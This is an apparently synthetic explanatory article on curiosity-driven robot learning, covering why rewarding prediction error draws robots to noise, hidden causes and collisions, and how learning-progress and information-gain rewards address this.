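# Why robots that seek unpredictability get stuck on noise and collisions

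## How a curious robot rewards itself

Artificial curiosity is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning that reward a machine for learning about its surroundings, whether or not it completes a task. In one of the oldest and simplest of these methods, a robot predicts what its sensors will register next and gets a larger reward the further the prediction is from the actual reading. Schmidhuber (1991) described both this method and its main weakness in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. The robot keeps returning to whatever is inherently unpredictable. Roboticists later illustrated this weakness with a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict the bounce.

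### Robots without a task

Most robots that learn by trial and error use reinforcement learning. The robot tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the action in the same situation if the reward was high. The algorithm is designed to maximize total future reward, usually giving later rewards less weight, so the robot also learns the unrewarded steps that lead to a rewarded one, and the whole sequence becomes a habit.

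Someone has to decide when a robot's reward is high, which is difficult for most of the tasks we might want a robot to do. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in many problems the reward is zero nearly all the time and positive only after a long sequence of correct actions. A robot learning to open a door may get no reward in its first thousand attempts, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, note that many real settings provide no outside reward at all. An engineer can add smaller rewards for partial success, but Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, consider these notoriously hard to design well, and the engineer has to design them again for each new environment.

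Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner argued in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) that a robot meant to keep learning all its life should eventually perform thousands of tasks, and that each task would need its own reward and its own series of easier practice versions. They doubted that engineers could choose the practice versions sensibly, because a task that looks easier to a person is often harder for the robot.

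According to *Reward-Zero* (2026), language models can now draft a reward from a written goal, but the draft may fit badly with what the robot observes, and someone still has to check that the robot cannot collect the reward without doing the job. Models that take in both pictures and text can also score a robot's performance, but in the *RoboReward* (2026) evaluations they did far worse at this than at other text and image tasks. All of these tools need a person to specify the goal first.

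Infants need no such goal to explore. They grasp, throw, bite, squash and shout at new objects, as Oudeyer and Kaplan note in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015), Stahl and Feigenson showed 110 infants aged 11 months either an object that behaved impossibly or a nearly identical but ordinary event. The infants learned more effectively about the impossible objects and explored them more. How they explored also depended on what they had seen. Smithsonian Magazine reported that infants who had watched a toy car seem to pass through a wall banged the car, while those who had watched it seem to roll across a gap without falling picked it up and dropped it.

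Infants are a good precedent for robots that explore without a task, but a weaker one for robots that seek surprise. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 8-month-olds watched a shape reappear in one of four places on a screen, one of which was more likely than the others. For each reappearance, the experimenters computed both how surprising it was and its information gain, meaning how much it should change the viewer's beliefs about where the shape tends to appear. Information gain best predicted the infants' looking, and surprise mattered less.

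Roboticists took from this psychology the idea of an intrinsic reward, which the robot computes from its own learning or predictions rather than from success at a task. "Intrinsic" is narrower than "internal". Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child who does homework because it may lead to a dream job. The motive comes from inside the child, but the homework is still a means to something else. Similarly, a reward that a robot computes from its battery level is internal but not intrinsic. Barto stresses that the learning algorithm doesn't need to change to use intrinsic rewards. It takes in a number, which can come from a game score or from the robot's own prediction errors.

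*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 ways to compute an intrinsic reward. Such a reward can also help a robot that has a task. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots without curiosity reached an 80.8 percent success rate after 120,000 rounds of training, twice as many as the fully curious robots needed.

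### Once round the loop

For example, a robot arm with a camera might sit in the dark next to a lamp with a push button. Its two readings are brightness and fingertip pressure, each from 0 to 1.

The robot's sensors read 0.2 for brightness and 0 for pressure, and its controller proposes pushing a button. Before the arm moves, the world model predicts the next readings. The world model is the part of the robot that learns to predict what it will sense next from what it senses now and what it does. It has no data about lamps yet, so it predicts that pressure will rise to 0.9 and brightness will stay at 0.2. The arm pushes the button, a lamp comes on, and the sensors read 0.8 for brightness and 0.9 for pressure. The robot compares these readings with the prediction, adjusts the world model to reduce the error, and passes the size of the original error to the reinforcement learning algorithm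 as the reward. Because the reward is large, the controller becomes more likely to choose the button again.

The size of the miss is the prediction error. If $s_t$ stands for the readings at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $f$ for the world model, then

$$e_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

which means: subtract each predicted reading from the reading that arrived, square the differences and add them up. For the lamp that gives $(0.2-0.8)^2 + (0.9-0.9)^2 = 0.36$. If the world model predicts a brightness of 0.7 the next time the arm pushes the button in the dark, the error is 0.01, and the reward has all but gone.

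Some papers leave out the squaring. Burda and colleagues start from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. Their model predicts a bell curve of fixed width, and the negative logarithm of a bell curve is the squared distance from its centre, apart from a scale factor and an added constant. For their purposes, surprisal and squared error are therefore the same quantity.

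Robots also differ in how they use prediction errors to choose actions. In the robots that Oudeyer and colleagues reviewed in 2007, another predictor learns to forecast the world model's error, and the robot takes the action with the largest forecast error. Schmidhuber's 1991 system used reinforcement learning and chose some actions at random so that the controller would keep trying actions it did not yet favour. The term "error-seeking robot" covers both designs, as long as they seek prediction error itself.

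### Why the error should fall

Schmidhuber justified rewarding a robot for its prediction errors with the assumption that a large error marks something its world model has not learned yet. The reward draws the robot there to practise, and because the world model learns from practice, "its predictions often will improve". Better predictions bring less reward for the same actions, so the controller turns to parts of the world that it still predicts badly. Schmidhuber calls the controller "bored" when this happens, but the word refers only to the drop in reward.

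If the assumption holds, nobody has to tell the robot what to study or when to stop, because the reward from the lamp fades at about the time the robot has mastered it. Designers still rely on this. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), an exploration system for automated guided vehicles, adds the world model's surprise to the task reward, which is expected to steer the vehicle towards regions where the model is inaccurate. Its description of the reward groups "novel or unpredictable situations" together, although novelty and unpredictability are different.

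Reducible error is the part of the prediction error that more data would remove. Someone who moves into a new house often guesses wrong about which switch works which light on the first evening, but hardly ever by the end of the week. Irreducible error is the part that remains however much data is collected. De Boer and colleagues use raindrops as their example of something random and unlearnable. Someone who spent a week at the window guessing where the next raindrop would hit the pavement would not get better at it.

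With squared distances the two parts separate neatly. Let $m$ be the average outcome of an action in a given situation, and $s'$ the outcome on one particular occasion. Then the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - s' \rVert^2 = \lVert f - m \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s' - m \rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert f - m \rVert^2$ is the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome, and practice can close it. The other term is the scatter of outcomes around their average, which no prediction can reduce. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) builds on the same fact. As a world model trains on squared error, it comes closer to predicting the average outcome, but its average error cannot fall below the scatter.

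They add that a robot with a small network may never get all the way to $m$, however long it trains, so for that robot the remaining gap is as permanent as the scatter. What counts as irreducible therefore depends on the robot's learner and sensors, and better sensors can make some of it reducible. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, notes that measuring something extra can shrink supposedly irreducible uncertainty.

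Many papers call the reducible part "epistemic" and the irreducible part "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, but these terms don't match exactly. Strictly, "aleatoric" covers only what is due to chance, and according to *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language models, schools of thought disagree about how to classify the errors of a model that is too simple for its subject. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that "epistemic" and "reducible by more training data" cannot be the same category. In Young's construction, a learner could look in two places. All its training data comes from the first, where the outcomes are fair coin flips, but the question is about the second, where a fixed but unknown bit determines the outcome. More coin flips give the learner no information about that bit, although a single look at the second place would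 reveal it.

A program with a fixed set of training data may be unable to gather more, but a robot can often move to where it can. "More data" therefore has to include whatever the robot could collect through its own actions, and the purpose of an intrinsic reward is to help it choose those actions well.

### When the assumption holds, and where it stops

According to Oudeyer and colleagues, seeking error has worked when the robot faces something learnable and deterministic, with noise that is the same everywhere. In other words, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, but the sensors add a little random jitter to every reading.

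Noise that is equal everywhere does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every reward and places still rank by how much the robot has left to learn there. Suppose the jitter contributes 0.05 wherever the robot goes, and the reducible error is 0.40 at a drawer and 0.10 at the lamp. The rewards are 0.45 and 0.15, so the robot goes to the drawer. Once practice has brought the drawer's reducible error down to 0.02, the reward there is 0.07 and the robot moves to the lamp. When it has learned everything, the reward is 0.05 everywhere and the robot has no reason to prefer one place over another.

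An experimenter can arrange a laboratory so that this is roughly true. In an uncontrolled environment, which nobody has prepared for the robot, some things are learnable and others are not, and the amount of noise varies from place to place. Oudeyer and colleagues call such an environment "muddy", a word they borrow from the roboticist Juyang Weng. They contrast it with the clean, preprocessed datasets for which statisticians and computer scientists had developed their methods of choosing informative examples. Those methods typically assume independent, bell-shaped noise. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik stress in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) that real-life data always contains cases the learner has not met before and keeps changing over time. They also observe that applications of curiosity to robotics remain limited.

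In a kitchen, for example, the lowest prediction error a robot can reach varies from place to place. Half the floor is smooth tile and half is loose rug, so the wheels slip by different amounts. A curtain moves in the draught, a radio plays, and a cat comes and goes. A robot rewarded for prediction error may get the same reward, say 0.45, from a drawer it has barely begun to learn about as from the curtain, about which it has already learned all it can.

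## 1990–1995: rewarding error, and the attraction to noise

Rewarding prediction error began as a way to stop a learning system from getting stuck on one action. Schmidhuber's 1990 conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, describes two neural networks that learn at the same time, a world model and a controller that relies on it to choose actions. If an imperfect world model makes one action look best, the controller may keep repeating that action, and the world model never gets the data on other actions that would correct its errors. Adding some randomness to the controller's outputs is one way to prevent this. The paper also mentions a "more sophisticated strategy", from a technical report of the same year, which gives the controller extra reward whenever the world model's expectations and reality disagree.

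In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a world model with one output that learned to predict the model's own error. The controller learned sequences of actions that maximized this output. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, later called it optimistic to have assumed that the world model would improve wherever its error was high.

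### A room without noise

At about the same time, Thrun and Moller, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Bonn, had a simulated robot seek out predicted error, and it worked well. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, they wanted an alternative to random exploration, which they compare to a child who keeps burning itself because it happens to be in its random phase. Their robot had to get from a start to a goal in a room with one obstacle.

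Thrun and Moller trained a second network, the competence map, to predict the world model's error for any position and action. The robot searched for actions with a high predicted error. Predictions became outdated for places the robot had not visited recently, so at every step they also trained the map on five random pairs of position and action, moving each prediction slightly towards the largest possible error, 1.0. The predicted error for a neglected place therefore rose gradually until the robot returned. A separate drive pulled the robot towards the goal and away from collisions, and a switching rule let one drive dominate at a time, since two opposing drives could leave the robot standing still.

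Every crash ended a run. A robot that moved at random crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs and learned no path to the goal. A robot that only pursued the goal crashed in 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one of the two equally good paths. The robot with the competence map crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both paths. Its world model was also the most accurate, with 0.4 percent of the initial error left, compared with 0.7 percent for the goal-seeking robot and 2.5 percent for the random one.

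Thrun and Moller assume that the robot learns most where its world model is least accurate. Noise would break this assumption, but the room they describe contains none. The map scales observed errors to stay below a ceiling, while its values for neglected places drift towards 1.0 regardless. Thrun and Moller always set the ceiling to 1, but they point out that a lower one would make rarely visited places more attractive. This might also have helped with noise, because a noisy patch could then never be as attractive as a place the robot had long neglected, and the robot would eventually leave the noise. However, the robot would try to explore more or less everything, which they concede is impossible in many larger problems.

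### Fourteen tries

Schmidhuber warned in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that an error-seeking robot gets stuck on noise where there is any. Suppose a robot has two actions and always takes the one with the larger prediction error. The first action's error starts at 1 and falls by 10 percent with each try. The second action is to look at a lamp that a random circuit turns on or off at each moment with equal probability. If the sensor reads 1 for on and 0 for off, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. After 14 tries, the first action's error drops below 0.25, so the robot switches to the lamp and never learns the rest of the first action.

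After $n$ tries, the error on the learnable action is $0.9^n$. After 13 tries it is 0.254, just above the lamp's 0.25. After the 14th it is 0.229, so the robot turns to the lamp. The lamp's error stays at 0.25 because the robot learns nothing there, and the error on the learnable action stays at 0.229 because the robot has stopped practising it. The robot therefore watches the lamp forever, although another 22 tries at the learnable action would have reduced that error to 0.023.

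With a hundred learnable actions, the robot would practise each until its error dropped just below 0.25 and then go to the lamp. The strongest source of noise within reach limits how well the robot learns everything else. Two independent lamps side by side give a squared error of 0.5, so the robot leaves the learnable action after only 7 tries.

A controller that plans further ahead also ends up at the lamp, because the reward for the learnable action can only shrink. Occasional random actions help a little. If the robot picks at random one time in ten, half of those picks are the learnable action, so it takes about 440 steps to make the 22 missing tries.

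Schmidhuber also objected that seeking error is a bad way to choose what to learn first. Some outcomes can be learned but depend on the robot's actions in complicated ways. Suppose the error for a hard action starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 percent per try, while the error for an easy one starts at 0.6 and falls by 10 percent per try. A robot that always picks the action with the larger error tries the hard action 511 times before it first tries the easy one, whose error it could have brought below 0.01 in 39 tries. Both problems arise because the robot cannot tell from the size of an error how much practice will reduce it.

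### Rewarding a change in reliability

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the robot for improvements in its world model. A separate confidence module receives the same input as the world model and learns to estimate how wrong the world model's prediction is likely to be, so a high output means low confidence. The module can be a table of how often the world model has been wrong in each situation, or a neural network that learns to predict the size of the error. After each action, the module updates its estimate using the error that just occurred, and the robot's reward is the amount by which the estimate fell.

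Let $\Delta c_{t+1}$ be the module's estimate before this adjustment minus its estimate afterwards, for the action taken at time $t$. From the present moment $t_0$ onwards, the controller tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge t_0} \gamma^{\,t-t_0}\, \Delta c_{t+1}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later changes less weight.

It may seem simpler to compare each error with the one before, but single errors jump about. If a random signal produces an error of 0.6 and then one of 0.1, that looks like rapid progress. The confidence module smooths this out. Suppose it moves its estimate $c$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards each new error $e$. The reward is then

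$$c - \bigl[c + \beta(e - c)\bigr] = \beta\,(c - e),$$

which is positive when the error is smaller than the module expected and negative when it is larger.

For the random lamp, the estimate settles at 0.25, the same as the error, so the reward is zero. For the learnable action, the estimate always lags behind the falling error. With $\beta = 0.5$, the estimate is soon about 1.25 times the current error, so the reward for each try is about an eighth of that error. On the 15th try, when the error-seeking robot switched to the lamp, the learnable action still gives a reward of 0.029 and the lamp gives none. The order of tasks also improves, because once the estimates have settled into lagging behind the errors, the easy action gives a reward of about 0.075 per try at the start and the hard one about 0.001.

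The module also has to learn, and this can distort the reward. If it initially predicts an error of 1 for the lamp, the robot earns a total reward of 0.75 for watching noise as the estimate falls to 0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$ that reward halves with each look, so the attraction is strong but short. An initial estimate that is too low has the opposite effect. If the module predicts no error for the learnable action, the first try earns a reward of $-0.5$, which discourages the robot from the practice it needs.

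Schmidhuber described an alternative without the confidence module. Another network learns to forecast how the next training step will change the world model's prediction, and the reward is the size of the forecast change. Training raises the world model's prediction each time the lamp comes on and lowers it each time the lamp goes off. These changes cancel out on average, so the forecast change for the lamp approaches zero.

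### The version with Q-learning

For the reinforcement learning algorithm, Schmidhuber used Q-learning, which Watkins had introduced in 1989. It keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. At every time step, the system goes through the following steps:

1. The controller proposes an action. With a fixed probability the robot carries it out, and otherwise it takes a random action.
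2. The world model predicts the result, the robot acts, and the sensors register the outcome. The world model trains on the outcome, and the confidence module trains on the error.
3. The system computes the reward $r_t$, which is the fall in the confidence module's estimate plus any reward for an outside task.
4. The algorithm moves its old estimate some way, set by a learning rate $\alpha$, towards the new reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

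$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1}, b)\right).$$

5. The controller learns to propose the action with the highest $Q$ in that situation.

The fourth step lets the robot cross familiar ground, where it gets no reward, to reach something it can still learn.

Q-learning works less well when the reward keeps disappearing. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, notes that the reward vanishes wherever the world model becomes perfect, so the values in $Q$ keep going out of date. In the small world of the 1991 experiment, constant updating was enough to keep them current. Standard Q-learning also assumes that the current sensor readings contain everything the robot needs to know, which is false if the robot has to remember what it saw a minute ago.

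### What the 1991 experiment tested

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiments for Schmidhuber. A simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states, and the world model had to predict how the environment would react. Some reactions followed fixed rules and others were random. The world model, the confidence module, the controller and $Q$ were all neural networks.

The experiment compared the curiosity reward with random search, the usual way to train a world model at the time. The measure was the world model's squared error, summed over the deterministic reactions only, so neither method was penalized for failing to predict the unpredictable ones. This error fell up to 10 times faster with the curiosity reward. The agent soon concentrated on states where its world model could still improve, while random search kept spending time in states where no improvement was possible.

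This is good evidence that the new reward beats moving at random in a world of this kind. It provides much less evidence about the old reward, because the experiment did not include an agent that sought prediction error. The prediction that such an agent would get stuck on the random states was well reasoned, but the paper did not test it. Bhaskara and Wang tested both rewards in the same noisy grid world in 2026, although their version of the improvement reward compares the error before and after a single training step and has no confidence module.

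The agent's environment was also simpler than a robot's. It moved among 100 separate states, so it could return to exactly the same situation many times. A robot with a camera in a continuous space hardly ever gets the same readings twice, so its confidence module has to work out which situations are alike, and it may get this wrong. Schmidhuber later gave an example in which this is easy. Every red box contains a new pattern that the robot can learn, and every blue box contains white noise. After opening some of each, the robot can learn to choose red boxes, even ones it has never seen. If all the boxes were grey, it could not choose between them in advance.

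### When the noise is what there is to learn

The world models described so far predict the next reading, and observing random outcomes does not help them do that. A world model can also learn probabilities. For example, it can learn whether a die is loaded even though it can't predict the next throw, but this requires data from many throws.

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, built an agent for this job. For each state and action, the agent counts how often each next state follows and divides by the number of tries. If $p_k$ is its estimate of the probability of next state $k$ before an observation and $p'_k$ its estimate afterwards, the reward is

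$$D = \sum_k \lvert p'_k - p_k \rvert .$$

This is a simple measure of information gain. Suppose the random lamp has been on 5 times and off 5 times, and now comes on. The estimate for "on" goes from 5/10 to 6/11 and the estimate for "off" from 5/10 to 5/11, a total change of 0.09. After 500 of each, one more observation changes the estimates by a total of only 0.001. The lamp is still just as unpredictable, but watching it now brings almost no reward. An action that always has the same result brings no reward after the first try, because the estimate is already correct. Storck and colleagues also tried two measures from information theory, which shrink at the same rate as this one when observations accumulate.

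Their first test world had 10 states and 10 actions. In nine of the states, nine actions left the agent where it was and the tenth moved it to the next state. In the last state, every action sent the agent to one of the 10 states at random, so nearly everything worth learning was there. An agent choosing at random reaches the last state about once in 46 steps, while one that always takes the action leading onwards reaches it every five or six. The curious agent learned to go straight to it. The table shows how far the agent's estimates remained from the true probabilities, so lower is better.

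| Actions taken | Random search | Reward for changed estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 65.49 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 3.88 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.30 |
| 65,536 | 2.03 | 0.88 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 |

The curious agent was far behind random search at first, and took more than 8,000 actions to overtake it in a world with only 100 combinations of state and action. Storck and colleagues explain that the agent needs a while to find out where it can expect to learn something. Its advantage was larger in a second world, built on the same plan with 100 states and 100 actions. Random search needed 1.6 billion actions to discover nearly all the randomness in that world, while the curious agent needed 26 million, about 60 times fewer.

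When an agent goes to the noisiest place in its world, its behavior looks like the failure Schmidhuber had described four years earlier, but its reward shrinks as its estimates settle. The error-seeking robot still gets 0.25 from the lamp on the thousandth look, as it did on the first. Neither test world contained a second noisy place, so the experiments do not show whether the agent would finish with one source of noise and move on to another.

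Storck and colleagues again compared their method only with random exploration, and named stronger competing methods they still wanted to try. They also wanted to replace the table of values with neural networks. In further experiments by Storck, curiosity had sped up work on an outside task in one environment and slowed it down in another.

Counting also misses some patterns, and Schmidhuber gives the digits of π as an example. A short program can compute all of them, but a learner that estimates each digit from the few before it will do no better than guessing. Once its estimates settle, its reward fades, and it abandons digits that a more capable learner could have predicted perfectly.

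Some robot builders kept the simpler reward, which used prediction errors directly. In 2005 Schmidhuber listed recent work by Singh and Barto as an example, and noted that Kaplan and Oudeyer had also used this reward before they switched to rewarding improvement.

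## 2004–2007: the robot that runs into a wall and three kinds of unlearnable situation

The robot that runs into a wall first appeared in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (2004), where Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed a robot that seeks learning progress, the fall in prediction error over time in situations of the same kind. They contrasted it with "naive curiosity algorithms" that send a robot wherever things are newest or least predictable. Such a robot might end up in chaotic situations that are dangerous and where it can learn nothing, and they gave the example, in parentheses, of "bumping very fast into walls".

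In 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues developed the remark into an argument that an error-seeking robot in an uncontrolled environment gets stuck on white noise, on situations too complex for its learning system, and on situations whose causes it cannot perceive. Such a robot might run fast into a wall and then keep doing it because it cannot predict the bounce.

Schmidhuber had already warned about white noise in 1991. The other two kinds of unlearnable situation involve things the robot cannot sense and things its learner cannot work out. These are a bigger problem for robot builders because they can occur even in a world with no randomness.

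### What the early experiments tested

Neither paper reports an experiment with the wall. In the 2007 simulation, a box-shaped robot with two wheels shared a room with a toy. The robot could set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound, and it learned to predict only its distance to the toy. The toy moved at random for one range of pitches, stood still for another, and jumped to the robot for a third.

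One version of this robot, called MAX, chose the actions for which it expected the largest prediction error. Every 100 actions, Oudeyer and colleagues tested how well it could predict the distance to the toy when the toy stood still. The robot can learn to predict this distance because it depends on the wheel speeds. At first MAX learned this more slowly than a robot that acted at random, because MAX spent its time in other situations, while a third of the random robot's actions gave it useful practice. Oudeyer and colleagues concluded that methods like MAX do not suit environments with unlearnable parts.

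This is evidence about white noise, since the toy's random movement was the only unlearnable part of the environment. The evidence is also fairly thin. The experiment was repeated 100 times, but the paper gives average results only for the random robot and its own progress-seeking one. For MAX, it shows just a typical curve.

Their physical robot, a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat, could not have tested the wall either, because it could not walk. It could turn its head, bash things with a leg and crouch to bite them. The wall was therefore an illustration, and how convincing it is depends on the reasoning behind it and on how predictable real collisions are.

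### Four parts of one error

Each of the three kinds corresponds to a term in the expected squared error. Let $x$ be the world model's input, which consists of the current readings and the chosen action, and let $y$ be one reading it has to predict. Let $h$ be a hidden variable that helps determine $y$ but that the robot cannot sense.

As explained earlier, the expected error is the scatter of outcomes around their average plus the squared gap between that average and the prediction. Both parts can be divided further. The scatter is the variance of $y$ given $x$, and the law of total variance, a standard identity, splits it in two:

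$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,h)\,\big|\,x\bigr] + \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,h]\,\big|\,x\bigr).$$

The first term on the right is noise, the scatter that would remain on average even if the robot could sense $h$. The second term comes from hidden causes and measures how much the average outcome varies when $h$ changes but everything the robot senses stays the same.

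In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) derive this split for predictions that leave out a relevant variable. In their example, the result of a die throw is pure chance to someone who measures nothing about it, but someone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation could predict the result exactly. All of the apparent noise would then come from hidden causes. How much of the variance counts as noise therefore depends on which variables we include in $h$.

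The same idea works for other measures of error. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) prove a version for a large family of them, mainly with language models in mind. If a user asks who won the race, for example, the hidden variable is which race the user means. In one test, they gave a model intact and damaged questions. The term for missing information separated the two with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The noise term scored only 0.54, and the term for the model's own error 0.52. So noise and hidden causes can be estimated separately, at least for questions of this kind.

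The gap between the prediction and the average outcome also has two parts. As before, $m(x)$ is the average outcome, $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, and $f(x)$ the current prediction. Let $g(x)$ be the best prediction that the learner can represent. The distance from $g$ to $m$ is excess complexity. Only the distance from $f$ to $g$ is left for the robot to learn. Averaged over the situations the robot meets, the whole error is

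$$\mathbb{E}(y-f)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,h)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,h]\mid x\bigr)}_{\text{hidden causes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(m-g)^2}_{\text{excess complexity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(g-f)^2}_{\text{still to learn}} .$$

The last two terms add up exactly only when averaged over situations, and only for suitable learners. Suppose a very simple learner has to make the same prediction everywhere, and the robot meets two situations equally often, with average outcomes of 0 and 1. The learner's best prediction is 0.5, but it currently predicts 0.2. In both situations the excess complexity is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the part still to learn is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, which makes 0.34. The actual squared gaps between the prediction and the average outcome are 0.04 in one situation and 0.64 in the other, which average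 0.34.

This works because adding or scaling predictions this learner can make always gives another prediction it can make. Fixed-size neural networks lack this property, so for them the sum is only approximate.

Only the last term is reducible error. An error-seeking robot gets the same reward for all four, and the first three never run out.

Gruber and colleagues also argue that researchers can ignore the limits of a large neural network only if every relevant input is available and free of measurement error. Many researchers think they can ignore these limits anyway, because such networks can represent almost any relationship. For a robot, a larger network can reduce the unpredictability due to excess complexity, but not the part due to hidden causes.

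More experience of the same kind doesn't reveal hidden causes, just as more coin flips did not help the learner in Young's example. A sensor that can tell materials apart would reveal what the wall is made of, but a thousand more bounces would not.

How error divides into reducible and irreducible parts also depends on how the robot gathers its data, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). If an error-seeking robot spends most of its time at a wall, $g$ is the best compromise for data gathered mostly there, so a learner with limited capacity may predict everything else less accurately.

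### A wall with two panels

Suppose a wheeled robot drives straight at a wall with two kinds of panel that look alike. It is equally likely to hit either kind. One sends it back at 0.3 times its impact speed, the other at 0.6 times. For simplicity, the robot rolls back at constant speed. Its world model has to predict how far it will be from the wall one second after the bounce.

If the robot hits the wall at speed $v$, in metres per second, it will be either $0.3v$ or $0.6v$ metres away after one second. The best guess is the average, $0.45v$. No panel ever returns the robot at that speed, so the guess is wrong by $0.15v$ every time, and the squared error is

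$$(0.15\,v)^2 = 0.0225\,v^2 .$$

At 1 m/s the error is 0.0225 square metres, and at 0.2 m/s it is 0.0009. The robot gets 25 times the reward by hitting the wall five times faster, so it learns to run fast. It would also learn to back away from the wall and take a run-up, because those steps lead to a larger reward.

Speed also determines which other activities the robot will neglect for the wall. Suppose it is also learning to push a box, and its prediction of where the box will stop is still wrong by 10 centimetres, a squared error of 0.01 square metres. If the robot's top speed is 0.2 m/s, it gets more reward from the box than from the wall, and it will practise with the box until the error is down to 3 centimetres. With a top speed of 1 m/s, it gets more than twice as much reward from the wall, so it leaves the box alone.

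This depends on what the world model predicts. If it predicted the fraction of its speed that the robot keeps, the squared error would be 0.0225 at any speed, and running fast would earn no extra reward. The robot would still be stuck at the wall, but it could hit the wall gently.

The noise term is zero in this example because each panel always sends the robot back in the same way. The whole error comes from a hidden variable, the type of panel. Other walls would produce exactly the same reward for different reasons. The table assumes that the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s and that the world model initially predicts 0.45 of that speed.

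| Wall | Source of the error | Reward for the first hit | Reward after long practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two panels that look alike | Hidden causes | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Two materials in stripes too narrow for the learner to follow | Excess complexity | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| One material that returns 0.3 or 0.6 by pure chance | Noise | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Two panels of different colours and a capable learner | Still to learn | 0.0225 | 0 |

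At the first hit, the robot cannot tell from its reward which wall it is facing. Only the last wall becomes boring.

Pure chance is the least realistic of the three explanations for why a robot can't predict how it will bounce off a wall. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that a bounce obeys the deterministic laws of classical mechanics, so it is predictable in principle. In practice, the robot would need perfect knowledge of the physical properties of its own body and the wall. Its sensors can't detect some of those properties, so the bounce has hidden causes. Even if the robot knew them all, its learner might not be able to compute the result, and then the bounce would also be too complex. The robot still receives the same reward for a bounce as it would for white noise.

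### How well real contact repeats

The argument assumes that bounces vary in ways the robot cannot predict. Roboticists have measured this many times, though for a different reason. A robot can do little with its hands and feet unless it can predict what happens when they touch something.

*The Nonsmooth Impact Direction (NSID) of Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an experiment similar to the two-panel example. The working end of a robot struck an aluminium surface and a coated chipboard surface, both at about 1.2 m/s. It bounced only slightly on the aluminium but clearly rebounded from the chipboard. For a robot that could not tell the two materials apart, the material would be a hidden variable much like the one in the example.

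When the surface and the command stay the same, impacts can produce similar results each time. In *Predicting Impact-Induced Joint Velocity Jumps on Kinematic-Controlled Manipulator* (2022), a robot arm hit a surface in 25 different ways, ten times each, and the sudden changes in its joint speeds varied little between repetitions. However, the arm was precise and the impacts were gentle, with an approach speed of only 0.12 m/s in 100 of the 250 trials.

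The closest experiment to the original example used flying robots. *Dynamic Modeling and Analysis of Impact-resilient MAVs Undergoing High-speed and Large-angle Collisions* (2023) reports collisions with rigid walls and soft mats, with each type of collision repeated ten times per robot. The rigid robot reached a peak acceleration of 235 m/s², about 24 times that of gravity, which could damage sensitive electronics. Fairly simple impact models described the results well, so a robot that hits a wall squarely and under good control might learn the bounce quite easily.

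Less controlled collisions vary much more. In an experiment for *STReSSD* (2020), a robot gripper repeatedly dropped a ball from the same position onto a sloping surface with a cup nearby. A ping-pong ball bounced into the cup 75 times out of 100, and another type of ball 35 times. If a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0, a robot's best prediction for the ping-pong ball is 0.75, with an expected squared error of 0.19. For the other ball it is 0.35, with an error of 0.23. Both errors are close to the 0.25 that an error-seeking robot gets from watching Schmidhuber's random lamp, although no part of the setup was designed to be random.

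### Finding the hidden variable

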